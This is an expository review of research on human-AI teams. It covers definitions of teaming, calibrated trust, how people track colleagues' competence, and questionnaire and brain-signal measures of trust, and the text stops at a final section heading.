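# Human-autonomy teaming: how people and AI systems judge each other's competence

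## What human-autonomy teams are and what calibrated trust means

In a human-autonomy team, at least one person and at least one AI system work interdependently toward a shared goal, and the AI system has some discretion over what it does. The AI teammate may be a robot, a decision aid or a software agent built on a language model. Researchers in computer science, robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) write about such teams and take much of their vocabulary from older work on teams of people.

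A pilot, nurse or programmer in such a team repeatedly has to decide whether to accept the AI's work, check it, or do the job without it. To decide well, they need some idea of the AI's competence, meaning how likely it is to do a given kind of task correctly. An AI that passes work to a person likewise needs an estimate of that person's competence.

### Interdependence and discretion

A human-autonomy team differs from a person with a tool mainly in two ways. Its members are interdependent, meaning that what each one achieves depends on what the others do. The AI system also has discretion, usually called agency or autonomy in the literature, meaning that it chooses some of its own actions instead of only carrying out commands. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*, O'Neill and colleagues (2022) define these teams by both criteria and add that the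 AI takes on a unique role. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, counts 76 empirical studies that meet these conditions.

*Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard contrast, which comes from aviation. An advanced autopilot makes difficult stability decisions on which the pilot's life depends, yet the pilot treats it as one more control, like an elevator button, because its function is rigid and easy to verify. But if an autonomous drone replaces the pilot's human wingman, the pilot has to give up control and count on the drone to respond well to threats that nobody specified beforehand.

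The da Vinci surgical robot counts as a tool because the surgeon guides its instruments from a console. By contrast, one experiment covered in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) involves a simulated medical team of four people and one AI. The people diagnose the patient and choose the treatment, while the AI suggests diagnoses and automatically ventilates the patient.

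A coding assistant that waits for a request is a tool. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes an agent that was present in the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It filed bug reports based on what it read in the chat and scheduled meetings nobody had asked for.

Both criteria come in degrees. Hughes and Habli borrow a scale of interdependence from the psychology of teams. At the lowest level, members contribute separately to a pooled result. The higher levels are work in sequence, back-and-forth work between two members, and work in which everyone acts jointly. When Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams", the largest cluster, with 18 studies, was what they call AI assistant setups. In these, the AI recommends something, such as a label for a photograph, and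 the human makes the final decision. The members depend on each other only a little, and the AI decides nothing. About a third of the experiments are therefore close to tool use, and Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from such teams apply to teams whose members share the lead.

A machine can also have discretion without being interdependent with people. Lyons and colleagues mention an automated warehouse cart that chooses its own goals and plans its own routes while steering around the people in the building. Hardly anyone would call it a teammate, despite its autonomy.

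Some authors require more than these two criteria. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent form of collaboration, combined with social bonding. Hughes and Habli note that a team normally lasts more than one interaction. Duration matters for judging competence, because a person who uses a system only once has little chance to learn what it is good at.

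### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). Trust is the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The question of trust therefore arises only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

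Trust on this definition is an attitude, distinct from the behavior of relying on an agent. Lee and See place it in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about an agent feed an attitude toward it, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Reliance is that behavior, such as accepting a recommendation, delegating a task or leaving a result unchecked. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what the operator does.

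People can also rely completely on an AI for a task even when they have little trust in its ability to do it. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that this can be sensible even when the AI does the task worse than the person would, if it frees the person for something more important. This complicates measuring trust, because an observer can't infer it solely from which recommendations a person accepts.

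Trustworthiness, finally, belongs to the party on the receiving end. It consists of the properties that make trust deserved. The usual list comes from a 1995 review by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See summarize. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a domain. Benevolence is the extent to which that person's motives are aligned with those of the person who trusts. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A brilliant colleague who hides mistakes has the ability and lacks the integrity. (Mayer and his co-authors define trust itself a little differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whether or not one can monitor them. In Lee and See's sequence that is an intention, one step after trust.)

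Ability applies easily to machines, but the other two properties need adapting. Lee and See replace the list with performance (what the automation does), process (whether its way of operating suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). They argue that automation has no intentions of its own, so a belief in its benevolence is a belief about its designer. Lyons and colleagues agree about automation but expect people to start attributing intentions to machines themselves as the machines become more autonomous.

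Competence corresponds to ability, and it is the easiest of these properties to measure, because one can count how often a system gets a kind of task right. But trustworthiness involves more than competence. The National Academies warn against assuming that team members share a goal, and describe how people could come to distrust an AI that performs well. The system may act on a wider range of information than the person has, so it may seem to the person to be pursuing a different goal.

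### Calibration, resolution and task specificity

Trust is calibrated when its level matches the other party's actual trustworthiness. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust. Lee and See illustrate both with cases that predate the current generation of AI. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

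A user's overall trust in an AI teammate can match its average accuracy and still be miscalibrated for each type of task. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on one type of task and 60% of the time on another, and the two types come up equally often. Its average accuracy is (90 + 60) / 2 = 75%. Assuming trust can be expressed as a percentage, a user who roughly knows the AI's overall record and trusts it 75% on everything is perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts it 15 points too little on the first type of task and 15 points too much on the second.

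How much this error lowers the team's score depends on how accurate the user is without the AI. Suppose the user gets 80% right on both types of task and hands a task over only when the AI seems more accurate. Because the user estimates the AI's accuracy at 75% on both types, the user keeps everything and the team scores 80%. Giving the AI only the first type would have brought 85%, the average of 90% and 80%. If the user gets only 70% right, the AI seems better on both types, so the user hands everything over and the team scores 75%, when handing over only the first type would have brought 80%. The same 75% estimate thus leads one user to underuse the AI and the other to overuse it, and each team loses five percentage points. A user who is right 95% of the time should keep every task and one who is right 50% of the time should hand them all over, so the error does not affect either. Under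 this rule, it does harm only when the user's accuracy lies between the AI's accuracy on one type and its accuracy on the other.

This user's trust lacks resolution, which Lee and See define as how precisely trust differentiates between levels of capability. They call resolution poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. Here a 30-point range of capability maps onto a single level of trust. Trust can also have good resolution but poor calibration. A second user who trusts the AI 60% on the first type of task and 30% on the second has the difference between them exactly right but is 30 points too low on both.

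Lee and See use "specificity" to describe what trust attaches to. Functional specificity is high when a person has a separate level of trust for each function of a system, and low when one level covers the whole system. Task specificity is the same idea applied to types of task, and the user in the example has none. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. A person needs it when, for instance, fog degrades a drone's cameras.

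Suppose a third user's trust matches the AI's accuracy on each task type, at exactly 90% on the first and 60% on the second. The AI will still fail at about ten of every hundred tasks of the first type, and the user can't tell which ten if their trust is 90% for every task. In the fullest sense, resolution is how well trust distinguishes the individual cases the AI will get right from those it will get wrong. This requires a sign that varies from case to case and occurs more often when the AI is wrong, such as a blurred image or an expression of doubt from the AI.

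### Judgment in both directions

So far, we have considered only how a person judges an AI. That is enough when the AI is a tool. But an AI teammate with discretion also has to judge people, because some of its choices depend on how competent they are. For the kind of task that the AI in the example gets right 60% of the time, it should pass the task to a colleague who is right 80% of the time, but do the task itself rather than pass it to one who is right 50% of the time. To make these choices, it needs an estimate of each colleague's competence.

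In human teams, knowledge is divided among the members, who share an understanding of who knows what. Psychologists call this a transactive memory system. Lyons and colleagues apply a version of this idea to machines. They list five requirements for a human-autonomy team, one of which is that the human and the machine share a picture of the team's strengths and weaknesses. But when they surveyed the field in 2021, they found little research on algorithms that would recognize gaps in a person's skill or errors in a person's performance and then offer help. The closest older technology was adaptive automation, which might detect from physiological signs that an operator is overloaded and then trigger a preset response. It tracks the operator's state at a given moment but doesn't assess the operator's skills.

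In an experiment that Lyons and colleagues describe, a software agent took one of three roles in a simulated drone crew. The mixed teams performed as well as all-human teams of novices, but their members volunteered less information to one another. In that task, members show that they have anticipated a teammate's needs by volunteering information.

More recent agents can do far more but still make mistakes about who does what. The agent in the study by Qadri and colleagues tagged one team's vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. This was a mistake about the vice president's role, so it doesn't show whether the agent could judge skill. But an agent that treats an executive as the person to fix a bug does not yet understand its team well enough to start estimating anyone's competence. Researchers call a machine's estimate of a teammate's competence artificial trust.

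### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Not everyone accepts that a machine can be a teammate, or that designers should present it as one. Defenders of the idea base their case mostly on how people cooperate. Lyons and colleagues argue that humans evolved habits of cooperation through group foraging and warfare, and that work with a highly autonomous and interdependent machine goes better when it draws on those habits. A pilot who can regard a drone wingman as a well-meaning partner, rather than an instrument, can concentrate on the mission instead of constantly monitoring and second-guessing the drone.

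There is evidence that people readily see machines as teammates. In an experiment with 56 people, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996, *Can computers be teammates?*) found that those who were told they were interdependent with a computer came to see themselves as its teammates. In a later survey that Lyons and colleagues cite, about a third of workers called the "intelligent" technology they used a teammate.

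In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman accepts that people respond socially to machines, but he denies that this shows machines built to invite such responses work best. He calls this inference "Nass's fallacy", and he can cite Nass's own later work with Victoria Groom against it. Groom and Nass wrote that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that the word "teammate" encourages people to expect a robot to fill a human role, and that people are bound to react negatively when it does not.

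Shneiderman adds two arguments. Computers are neither legally nor morally responsible for anything, so calling them teammates obscures who is. The metaphor also leads designers to copy human abilities when computers have better ones. He describes a rescue robot whose designers had it send text messages describing its camera's view, when a photograph would have given the operator more information faster. He doesn't object to users calling their computers teammates, but he wants designers to build "supertools" and remotely operated "tele-bots", which combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control.

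Sarkar (2023) objects to the related word "collaboration" for a different reason, arguing that it takes credit for the AI's work away from the people whose labor went into it, many of them in the Global South.

Shneiderman's argument fits his own examples well, because the da Vinci robot, the Mars rovers and remotely piloted aircraft all have operators who direct them. It fits less well for an AI system that reads a team's chat all day and acts unprompted, because no one directs it, even if we call it a tool. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes a middle position for military systems. Soldiers would act as "handlers" who treat the AI as a teammate and are accountable for what it does, without anyone having to believe that it really is an agent.

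Calling an AI a "teammate" rather than a "tool" can affect how people assign responsibility, but not all the evidence fits Shneiderman's argument. Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reported that ownership of errors became unclear once a language model started to feel like a collaborator, and some put off using capable systems for that reason. They also found the teammate framing useful for brainstorming, where nothing is final. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible when the human worked with an AI. In one of its experiments, 602 participants considered a case from a bank's loan department. Where the harm was serious, they rated the human's responsibility about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale if the partner was an AI than if it was another person. The experiment did not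 test whether calling the same AI a teammate rather than a tool changes these ratings, which is the question in dispute.

A teammate-like manner could distort judgments of competence by changing how much people trust a system without any change in how well it works. The interviews by Qadri and colleagues include a fairly clear example. Their agent had instructions to be friendly and sociable, and one user trusted it more because its personality seemed to show a deeper understanding of the team. Others disliked the same behavior, and one said, "My teammates are humans". Neither reaction is evidence of how often the agent's bug reports are correct.

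People who describe an AI system as a teammate don't necessarily have a high opinion of it either. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week classroom study, students worked with one of two versions of an AI agent. Those who had the version rated less helpful used more teammate vocabulary in their reflections. The estimated difference was large but imprecise (an effect size of 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 2.12), and word counts are a rough measure of what someone thinks.

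Qadri and colleagues use the word in a narrow sense, for a system that works inside a team, without implying that it is a person. That leaves open how much discretion such a system should get. The people they interviewed tended to think that an agent should earn discretion step by step, which only makes sense if someone keeps track of what the agent does well.

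## How people in teams learn who is good at what

People keep track of what their colleagues do well, usually without writing it down. A programmer who joins a team starts with job titles and first impressions. After a few weeks she has seen whose fixes hold up and whose cause new bugs. She remembers this by person and by subject, so she asks one colleague about the database and another about the user interface, and she gives their opinions different weight when they disagree. She changes her mind about colleagues when they improve or start making mistakes. Psychologists have studied each of these steps and found that people are much better at some than at others.

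### First impressions and swift trust

Members of a temporary team may have only first impressions to go on. In 1996, Debra Meyerson and colleagues introduced the term "swift trust" for the way people in such teams act as if they trusted one another from the start and check later whether the trust holds up. They have no time to gather evidence about individuals, so they rely on categories. For example, a surgeon who has never met the anesthetist on duty trusts them because the hospital employs them as an anesthetist.

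How well people can judge a teammate by category depends on how closely the category is linked to competence. A medical license is decent evidence, but people in temporary teams also sort one another by tone of voice and style of dress. Some critics regard swift trust as a way of managing risk rather than as trust. In Lee and See's terms, it might be reliance without the attitude of trust, since a surgeon has to start the operation whatever they think of the anesthetist.

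First impressions of competence can also last. The National Communication Association describes research on group discussions in which ratings of members' competence after the first minute were the best predictor of the ratings at the end. The early ratings may have been accurate, since someone who argues well in the first minute may argue well throughout. But a discussion seldom reveals who was right, so a mistaken first impression can easily go uncorrected.

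### Learning from a track record

A record of successes and failures is better evidence of skill than a job title. Boorman, O’Doherty and colleagues (2013) studied how people learn from such a record in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*. They had 25 participants bet on advisers while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In each round an imaginary stock went up or down, and an adviser predicted which. Before seeing the prediction, the participant bet for or against the adviser, and won or lost a dollar. The researchers described some advisers as people, each shown as a face, and others as algorithms, each shown as an abstract pattern. Each adviser had a fixed accuracy, from 30% to 70%, which the participants had to work out for themselves.

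The straightforward way to estimate an adviser's accuracy is to count its correct and incorrect predictions. If an observer starts with no idea how accurate the adviser is and considers every value equally likely, the best estimate after s correct and f incorrect predictions is (1 + s) / (2 + s + f). The estimate for a new adviser is therefore 50%. After 7 correct predictions out of 10, it is 8/12, or 67%, and one more mistake lowers it to 8/13, or 62%. After 70 correct out of 100, it is just under 70%, and one more mistake lowers it by less than a point. As long as the adviser's accuracy stays the same, each mistake should matter less as the number of predictions grows.

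The participants' bets best fit a slightly different model, in which they update their estimate of an adviser's accuracy twice in each round. When they see the adviser's prediction, they count agreement with their own view as a success and disagreement as a failure. When they learn the outcome, they count a correct prediction as a success and a wrong one as a failure. If a new adviser agrees with the participant and turns out to be right, that makes two successes, and the estimate rises from 50% to 75%. If the adviser disagrees and turns out to be right, that makes one failure and one success, so the estimate stays at 50% even though the adviser knew better than the participant.

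The actual bets on human advisers followed this pattern closely. Participants gave people substantial credit for a correct prediction if they agreed with it, and hardly any if they disagreed. Agreement made little difference to the credit they gave algorithms for correct predictions. Participants also penalized people less than algorithms for wrong predictions they agreed with. The two kinds of adviser differed only in their picture and description. The brain scans showed much less of a difference between them. Regions that people use to think about other minds tracked the expertise of both, and the researchers found no region that tracked the expertise of only one.

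Rewarding agreement is a mistake in this game, because an adviser's accuracy had nothing to do with how the stock was moving. It is easier to defend outside the laboratory, because sound predictions can fail through bad luck, and an observer's own opinion of a prediction is some evidence of whether it was sound. But this evidence is least reliable when the observer knows least, which is also when a good adviser would be most useful.

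People who estimate an adviser's accuracy well may still not act on that estimate consistently. The model of Boorman and colleagues includes a number for how consistently participants followed their estimates. At the average value of this number, someone who estimates an adviser's accuracy at 67% bets on that adviser only about 68% of the time, although always doing so would earn the most. If the estimate is right, this person wins about 56% of the bets instead of 67%. The average leaves out three other volunteers, whom the researchers had excluded because their bets showed no sign of learning.

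Participants had only one skill to judge in each of these advisers. As Boorman and colleagues point out, a real forecaster might be good with stocks and bad with bonds. In *Task Allocation in Teams as a Multi-Armed Bandit*, Marjieh, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) studied a problem closer to that one. Participants repeatedly assigned three kinds of task to themselves and two bot teammates. The tasks were categorizing a blurry image, detecting a voice command in noise and solving an anagram. Participants had nine accuracies to learn, one for each team member on each kind of task, including three of their own.

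Giving a task, such as an anagram, to a teammate who has never tried one reveals something about that teammate, but the team may miss an answer that the best known solver would have got right. There are standard algorithms for this trade-off. One gives each task to whoever has the highest optimistic estimate, which makes it more likely that members with short records will be tried. Participants successfully combined what they had learned about their teammates, and in some cases did as well as the algorithms. People can therefore keep separate estimates for separate skills, at least with two teammates and three skills.

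### Transactive memory and shared mental models

When people stay together for a while, their estimates of one another's abilities start to affect who learns what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner described this in 1985, at first for couples. If one partner handles the taxes and the other the children's doctors, each can forget most of the other's subject as long as they remember whom to ask. This arrangement is called a transactive memory system.

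Wegner described how groups remember using three stages from the psychology of individual memory. In encoding, members learn who knows which subjects and come to treat someone as responsible for each. In storage, new information goes to the person responsible for its subject. In retrieval, a member who needs the information asks that person. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the members return to encoding and revise their view of who knows the subject.

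Experiments on memory fit this account. People who recall something as a group usually remember less than the same number of people working separately. According to *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring*, this loss disappears when couples or friends work together but not when strangers or acquaintances do. Experiments by Andrea Hollingshead suggest that couples divide the work rather than simply communicate better. Couples memorized more words between them than pairs of strangers did, apparently because each partner skipped words in the other's area of expertise.

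Work groups can build such a system through training. Diane Liang and colleagues found that groups whose members had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors than groups whose members had received the same training separately. Separately trained groups still did worse when the researchers gave them a team-building exercise, which suggests that the benefit of training together didn't come just from members liking each other more. In 2000, Moreland and Myaskovsky gave members a ranking of everyone's skills but let them have no contact before the task. This also improved performance, so the groups needed information about skills, and conversation was only one way to get it. In *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems* (2021), Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues reviewed 64 studies and likewise concluded that these systems form through communication about expertise,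 but that members don't have to talk to each other directly.

Most researchers measure transactive memory with a questionnaire that Kyle Lewis published in 2003. It has three components. Specialization is the extent to which members know different things. Credibility is the extent to which they believe the others' knowledge is accurate. Coordination is how smoothly they work together without much explicit planning. *When curiosity counts more* explains how each could improve performance: specialists don't duplicate one another's knowledge, people who find their teammates credible spend less time checking them, and coordination makes it clear who does what.

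But credibility in this sense is a belief, and it can be mistaken. A team that never checks its supposed expert will score high on credibility even if the expert is incompetent. The questionnaire measures how much team members trust a teammate, but not how well calibrated that trust is to the teammate's competence. A high score is a good sign only if the team had some way of finding out who was competent.

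Team members also need some knowledge in common, such as what the task requires, who has which role and what normally happens next. Researchers call this a shared mental model. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, give examples of both kinds of knowledge. Software developers specialize in different components and use transactive memory to know whom to consult about each. In aviation, a shared mental model lets crew members anticipate when one will hand a job to another. In a trauma team, shared expectations about roles let specialists start work quickly, and the specialists can still adapt to unusual cases.

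Shared mental models help explain how swift trust can work. A surgeon who doesn't know the anesthetist still knows what anesthetists do and when, so a departure from the routine is easy to notice. Knowing the individuals also helps. *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying* reports that teams whose members had got to know each other in earlier training did better in a stressful simulation.

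### Hidden profiles and named experts

A team can have all the knowledge it needs and still fail to use it. The standard way to study this comes from Stasser and Titus (1985), who distinguished shared information, which everyone in a group has before the discussion, from unshared information, which only one member has. Suppose three people are choosing between candidates A and B. All three know the same three strengths of B. A has six strengths, but each person knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each person therefore sees three points for B and two for A, and prefers B. If they pooled what they knew, they would find six points for A and three for B. This is called a hidden profile, because no member can tell from their own information that A is the better choice.

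Discussion often fails to reveal who is good at what, because groups mostly talk about what everyone already knows. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of three physicians diagnosed two hypothetical cases after each physician received some information that the others lacked. Information that all three had was more likely to come up, and came up earlier. Conversation itself is part of the reason. Chen and colleagues mention that people forget ideas while they wait to speak, hold back ideas that others might judge, and agree too early.

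Groups can be much more likely to solve a problem when they believe they have enough evidence to do so. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992), students read a murder mystery and then discussed it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to determine who was guilty, while others believed they did not and would have to make a judgment. When critical clues were unshared, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence identified the culprit, compared with 35% of the others. A group that expects a provable answer has a reason to keep looking for the missing clue.

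In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, Stasser and colleagues (1995) then tested whether it helps to know who knows what. Three people again discussed a homicide, and each had extra clues about some of the suspects. In some groups, the researchers told everyone which member had extra clues about which suspect. These groups mentioned more of the unshared clues and were more likely to find the culprit. In other groups, the researchers only told each member privately which suspect they would get more information about, and this did not help. Apparently, the other members also need to know who the expert is.

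Not every member of a team may need to know who its expert is. In an experiment described by Social Science Space (2013), groups made a decision about a fictional company. The researchers gave one member of each group more information than the rest and varied how many members knew who this expert was. Groups in which a majority knew discussed unique information much more thoroughly than groups in which half or fewer did. The researchers had expected this because they thought discussion might change suddenly once most members recognized the expert.

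Knowing one's teammates can partly replace an announcement of who knows what. *Group Composition and Decision Making* used the same kind of murder mystery with groups of friends, groups of strangers and groups in which two members knew each other. The strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but the groups that contained acquaintances did best when each member had unique clues. Knowing one's teammates therefore seems to help when they have different information, and can be a slight disadvantage when they don't.

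### Weighing opinions of unequal quality

In a murder mystery, the expert can show everyone a clue, and they can all see that it matters. Teams often have no such evidence to inspect. When two radiologists disagree about a faint shadow on an image, for example, each can say only what they see and how sure they are, and they have to decide how much weight to give each opinion.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes a simple experiment by Bahrami and colleagues. Two people privately compared the contrast of brief visual displays, then discussed any disagreement and settled on a joint answer. Pairs did better than their better member alone when both people were about equally sensitive to contrast, but not when one was much less sensitive. Researchers call it complementarity when a pair outperforms its better member.

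The proposed explanation is that people communicate their confidence, which depends on both how strong a difference they saw and how noisy their perception is. A partner who hears only "I'm fairly sure" can't tell whether a poor observer had a strong impression or a good observer had a weak one.

Suppose two people make a judgment together and always go with the more confident one. If their errors are independent and their confidence is honest, their joint sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂) / √2, where s is each person's sensitivity, the inverse of the noise in their perception. Two people with a sensitivity of 1 each reach 1.41 together. If one has 1 and the other 0.2, they reach only 0.85, which is worse than the better one alone. The pair gains only if the weaker member has at least about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. If the two knew how reliable each of them was and weighted what they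 had seen accordingly, they would reach √(s₁² + s₂²). That is 1.02 in the unequal case, so even a poor partner would help a little.

Going with the more confident member also rewards people who exaggerate. A member who always expresses twice the confidence they feel wins more disagreements without being right more often. Teammates tend not to correct for this. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, members of small groups match one another's expressed confidence, so the weaker member sounds as sure as the stronger one and the difference in ability is harder to notice.

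In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) measured how much weight people gave a partner's opinion relative to their own in a perceptual task, and compared this with the best weighting given the two partners' competence. Participants in Denmark, Iran and China gave the two opinions nearly equal weight regardless of who was better, even when the researchers told them about the gap in competence or paid them for the accuracy of the joint decision. Mahmoodi and colleagues call this the equality bias.

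The bias affects both partners. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* summarizes earlier experiments in which the better partner gave the worse one's opinion too much weight and the worse partner gave the better one's too little. This does more harm the more the partners differ in accuracy. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, on questions with two possible answers. If they always follow the better one when they disagree, they get 90% right. If each gets their way in half of the disagreements, they get 75% right, the average of the two. If both are right 80% of the time, they get 80% right whomever they follow.

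The bias persists after feedback, so ignorance of the gap can't fully explain it. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating each other as equals might help people avoid conflict or spread responsibility for a difficult decision. The experiment with the hormone oxytocin offers a little support for a social cause. Between 49 and 60 minutes after taking it, better members were less likely to follow the worse member's view, and worse members were more likely to follow the better one's. But the researchers had expected oxytocin to make joint decisions worse, and this improvement emerged in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication.

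Differences between the tasks may explain why groups make good use of a named expert while pairs who know about a gap in competence ignore it. Naming an expert in the murder mystery changes who speaks and what the group discusses, and once someone shares a clue, the others can judge it for themselves. The perceptual task has no clues to share, so the weaker partner has to give up their own opinion on the other's word alone.

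People also give up more by deferring in the pair. In the study by Stasser and colleagues, each member had extra information about some suspect, so a member who deferred on one suspect could expect the others to defer on another. The perceptual task involves only one skill, so the less skilled partner would have to defer almost every time. In the study by Marjieh and colleagues, participants assigned the work themselves and their teammates were bots, so they could act on differences in ability without slighting anyone. This account is plausible, but it compares experiments that differ in many ways at once. A direct test would be to give the same pair either an expert role or a score on the same task and see which one they follow.

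### Changing one's mind about a teammate

Estimates of competence go out of date because people learn, get tired and move to work they have never done. The counting rule adapts poorly to such changes, since after a hundred observations a new one barely changes the estimate. An observer who expects change should give recent evidence more weight. Participants in the study by Boorman and colleagues seem to have done so, because an adviser's latest predictions affected their bets more than earlier ones did.

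Researchers disagree about how readily people revise their opinions of each other. Chen and colleagues cite longitudinal studies of teams in which people quickly replace early impressions with judgments based on experience, relying more on teammates who perform well and reassessing that reliance after failures. In contrast, *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* describes how people often keep trusting someone despite evidence that they should not. The difference may partly depend on how clear the evidence is. A teammate's missed deadline is hard to overlook, but people may not notice a bad argument in a meeting if they never learn the right answer.

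What people conclude from a failure also depends on why they think it happened. In behavioral experiments that Chen and colleagues cite, people typically go on relying on a capable partner who sometimes makes mistakes, but withdraw quickly when they infer deception or bad intent. This makes sense because an honest mistake on a database query is evidence about a person's skill with databases, while a lie about having tested the query gives teammates reason to doubt everything else that person reports, including what they say they are good at. Chen and colleagues add that beliefs about someone's competence mainly determine whether people delegate work to them, while beliefs about benevolence and integrity affect whether people share information with that person.

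### What a team member has to be able to do

To judge and use teammates well, a team member needs at least five capacities, whether it is a person or a machine.

1. It needs a memory of each partner that lasts from one task or meeting to the next. Without one, every partner goes back to 50% each time, however long their record.
2. It needs a separate estimate for each type of task, for its own competence as well as for each partner's.
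3. It has to pay attention to intentions, and respond differently to a partner who made a mistake and a partner who tried to mislead it.
4. It has to revise its estimates. New evidence should count for a lot when the record is short and for less when it is long, unless there are signs that the partner has changed. A partner who was right when the team member was wrong should get full credit.
5. It has to defer when deference is due, by asking the partner who knows and giving way to the more competent one in a disagreement, even if that partner sounds less confident or has a lower rank. Only its decisions can reveal whether it does this, because a team member may state a partner's accuracy correctly and still give the partner's opinion the wrong weight.

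## How trust and its calibration are measured

People don't always act on their judgments of a teammate, so the choice of measure matters when researchers study trust in an AI. They can ask people how much they trust it, look for signs of trust in brain activity, or observe what people do with its advice. These methods often give different results, and a high or low score on any of them doesn't by itself show whether the trust is calibrated.

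### Questionnaires and repeated ratings

The best-known questionnaire is a list of 12 statements that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. After working with a system, people rate how much they agree with each statement from 1 to 7. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses a wording in which five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the person is wary of it. Six express trust, for example that the system is dependable or has integrity, and the last is about the person's familiarity with the system.

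Researchers either combine the questionnaire answers into one score or score trust and distrust separately. A pilot may find an autopilot dependable but remain wary of it, which is a sensible attitude toward a system that rarely fails. A combined score would place this pilot near the middle of the scale, along with people who have no opinion.

Several of the statements concern intentions or harm, which may have little to do with whether people follow advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI separately, and only trust in its competence predicted how much people relied on it.

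Because twelve statements are too many to answer repeatedly during a task, McGrath and colleagues developed a version with three. According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on both versions changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Even one question may be enough to detect a change. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two established questionnaires with a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust.

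These scales may not suit an AI teammate. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) set out to evaluate them for this purpose, because they were designed for either human relationships or automation and may miss what is specific to mixed teams.

Ratings during a task show changes that a questionnaire at the end would average out. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025), ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed objects on a rack with either 90% or 30% accuracy. They could move a slider between no trust and complete trust whenever they liked. Using a slider interrupts the task less than answering a questionnaire, but researchers learn nothing when a participant leaves it alone. Bales and colleagues also don't claim that a rating of 0.7 means the same thing for different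 people.

Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* that people may also give the answer they think makes them look good. But even an honest rating can't establish calibration on its own, because it isn't in the same units as the AI's performance. If someone gives an AI 5 out of 7 and the AI is right 80% of the time, we can't tell whether 5 is too high. It would be better to ask how many of the next 100 answers the person expects to be right, since researchers can compare that number with the AI's record.

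### Brain signals

A sensor could in principle track trust continuously without people having to report it. Bales and colleagues recorded the students' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, using 62 electrodes. They built a separate model for each student to predict the slider's position. Measures of how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together predicted the position better than signal strength alone.

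Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to measure changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. It responds more slowly than EEG but locates activity more precisely. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 38 students worked in pairs with a software agent to decide where to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The researchers found it feasible to predict whether a student would trust the agent from the 15 seconds of fNIRS data before the decision. They also cite an earlier fNIRS experiment in which a classifier detected suspicion with an average accuracy of 76% in people whose data it had not been trained on. Those people were judging information from another person, so the figure may not apply to trust in a machine.

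Whether 76% accuracy is impressive depends on how often people were suspicious. If they were suspicious half the time, guessing would give 50%, but if they were suspicious 70% of the time, a classifier could reach 70% by always answering "suspicious".

These signals may not be specific to trust. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, left physiological measures of trust out of their analysis because the ones they had judged suitable for aviation track arousal, which is closer to stress. The models also share the weaknesses of the data researchers train them on. A model trained on slider ratings can at best predict how a person would have rated their trust, which doesn't show whether the AI deserved that much trust.

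### Weight of advice and appropriate reliance

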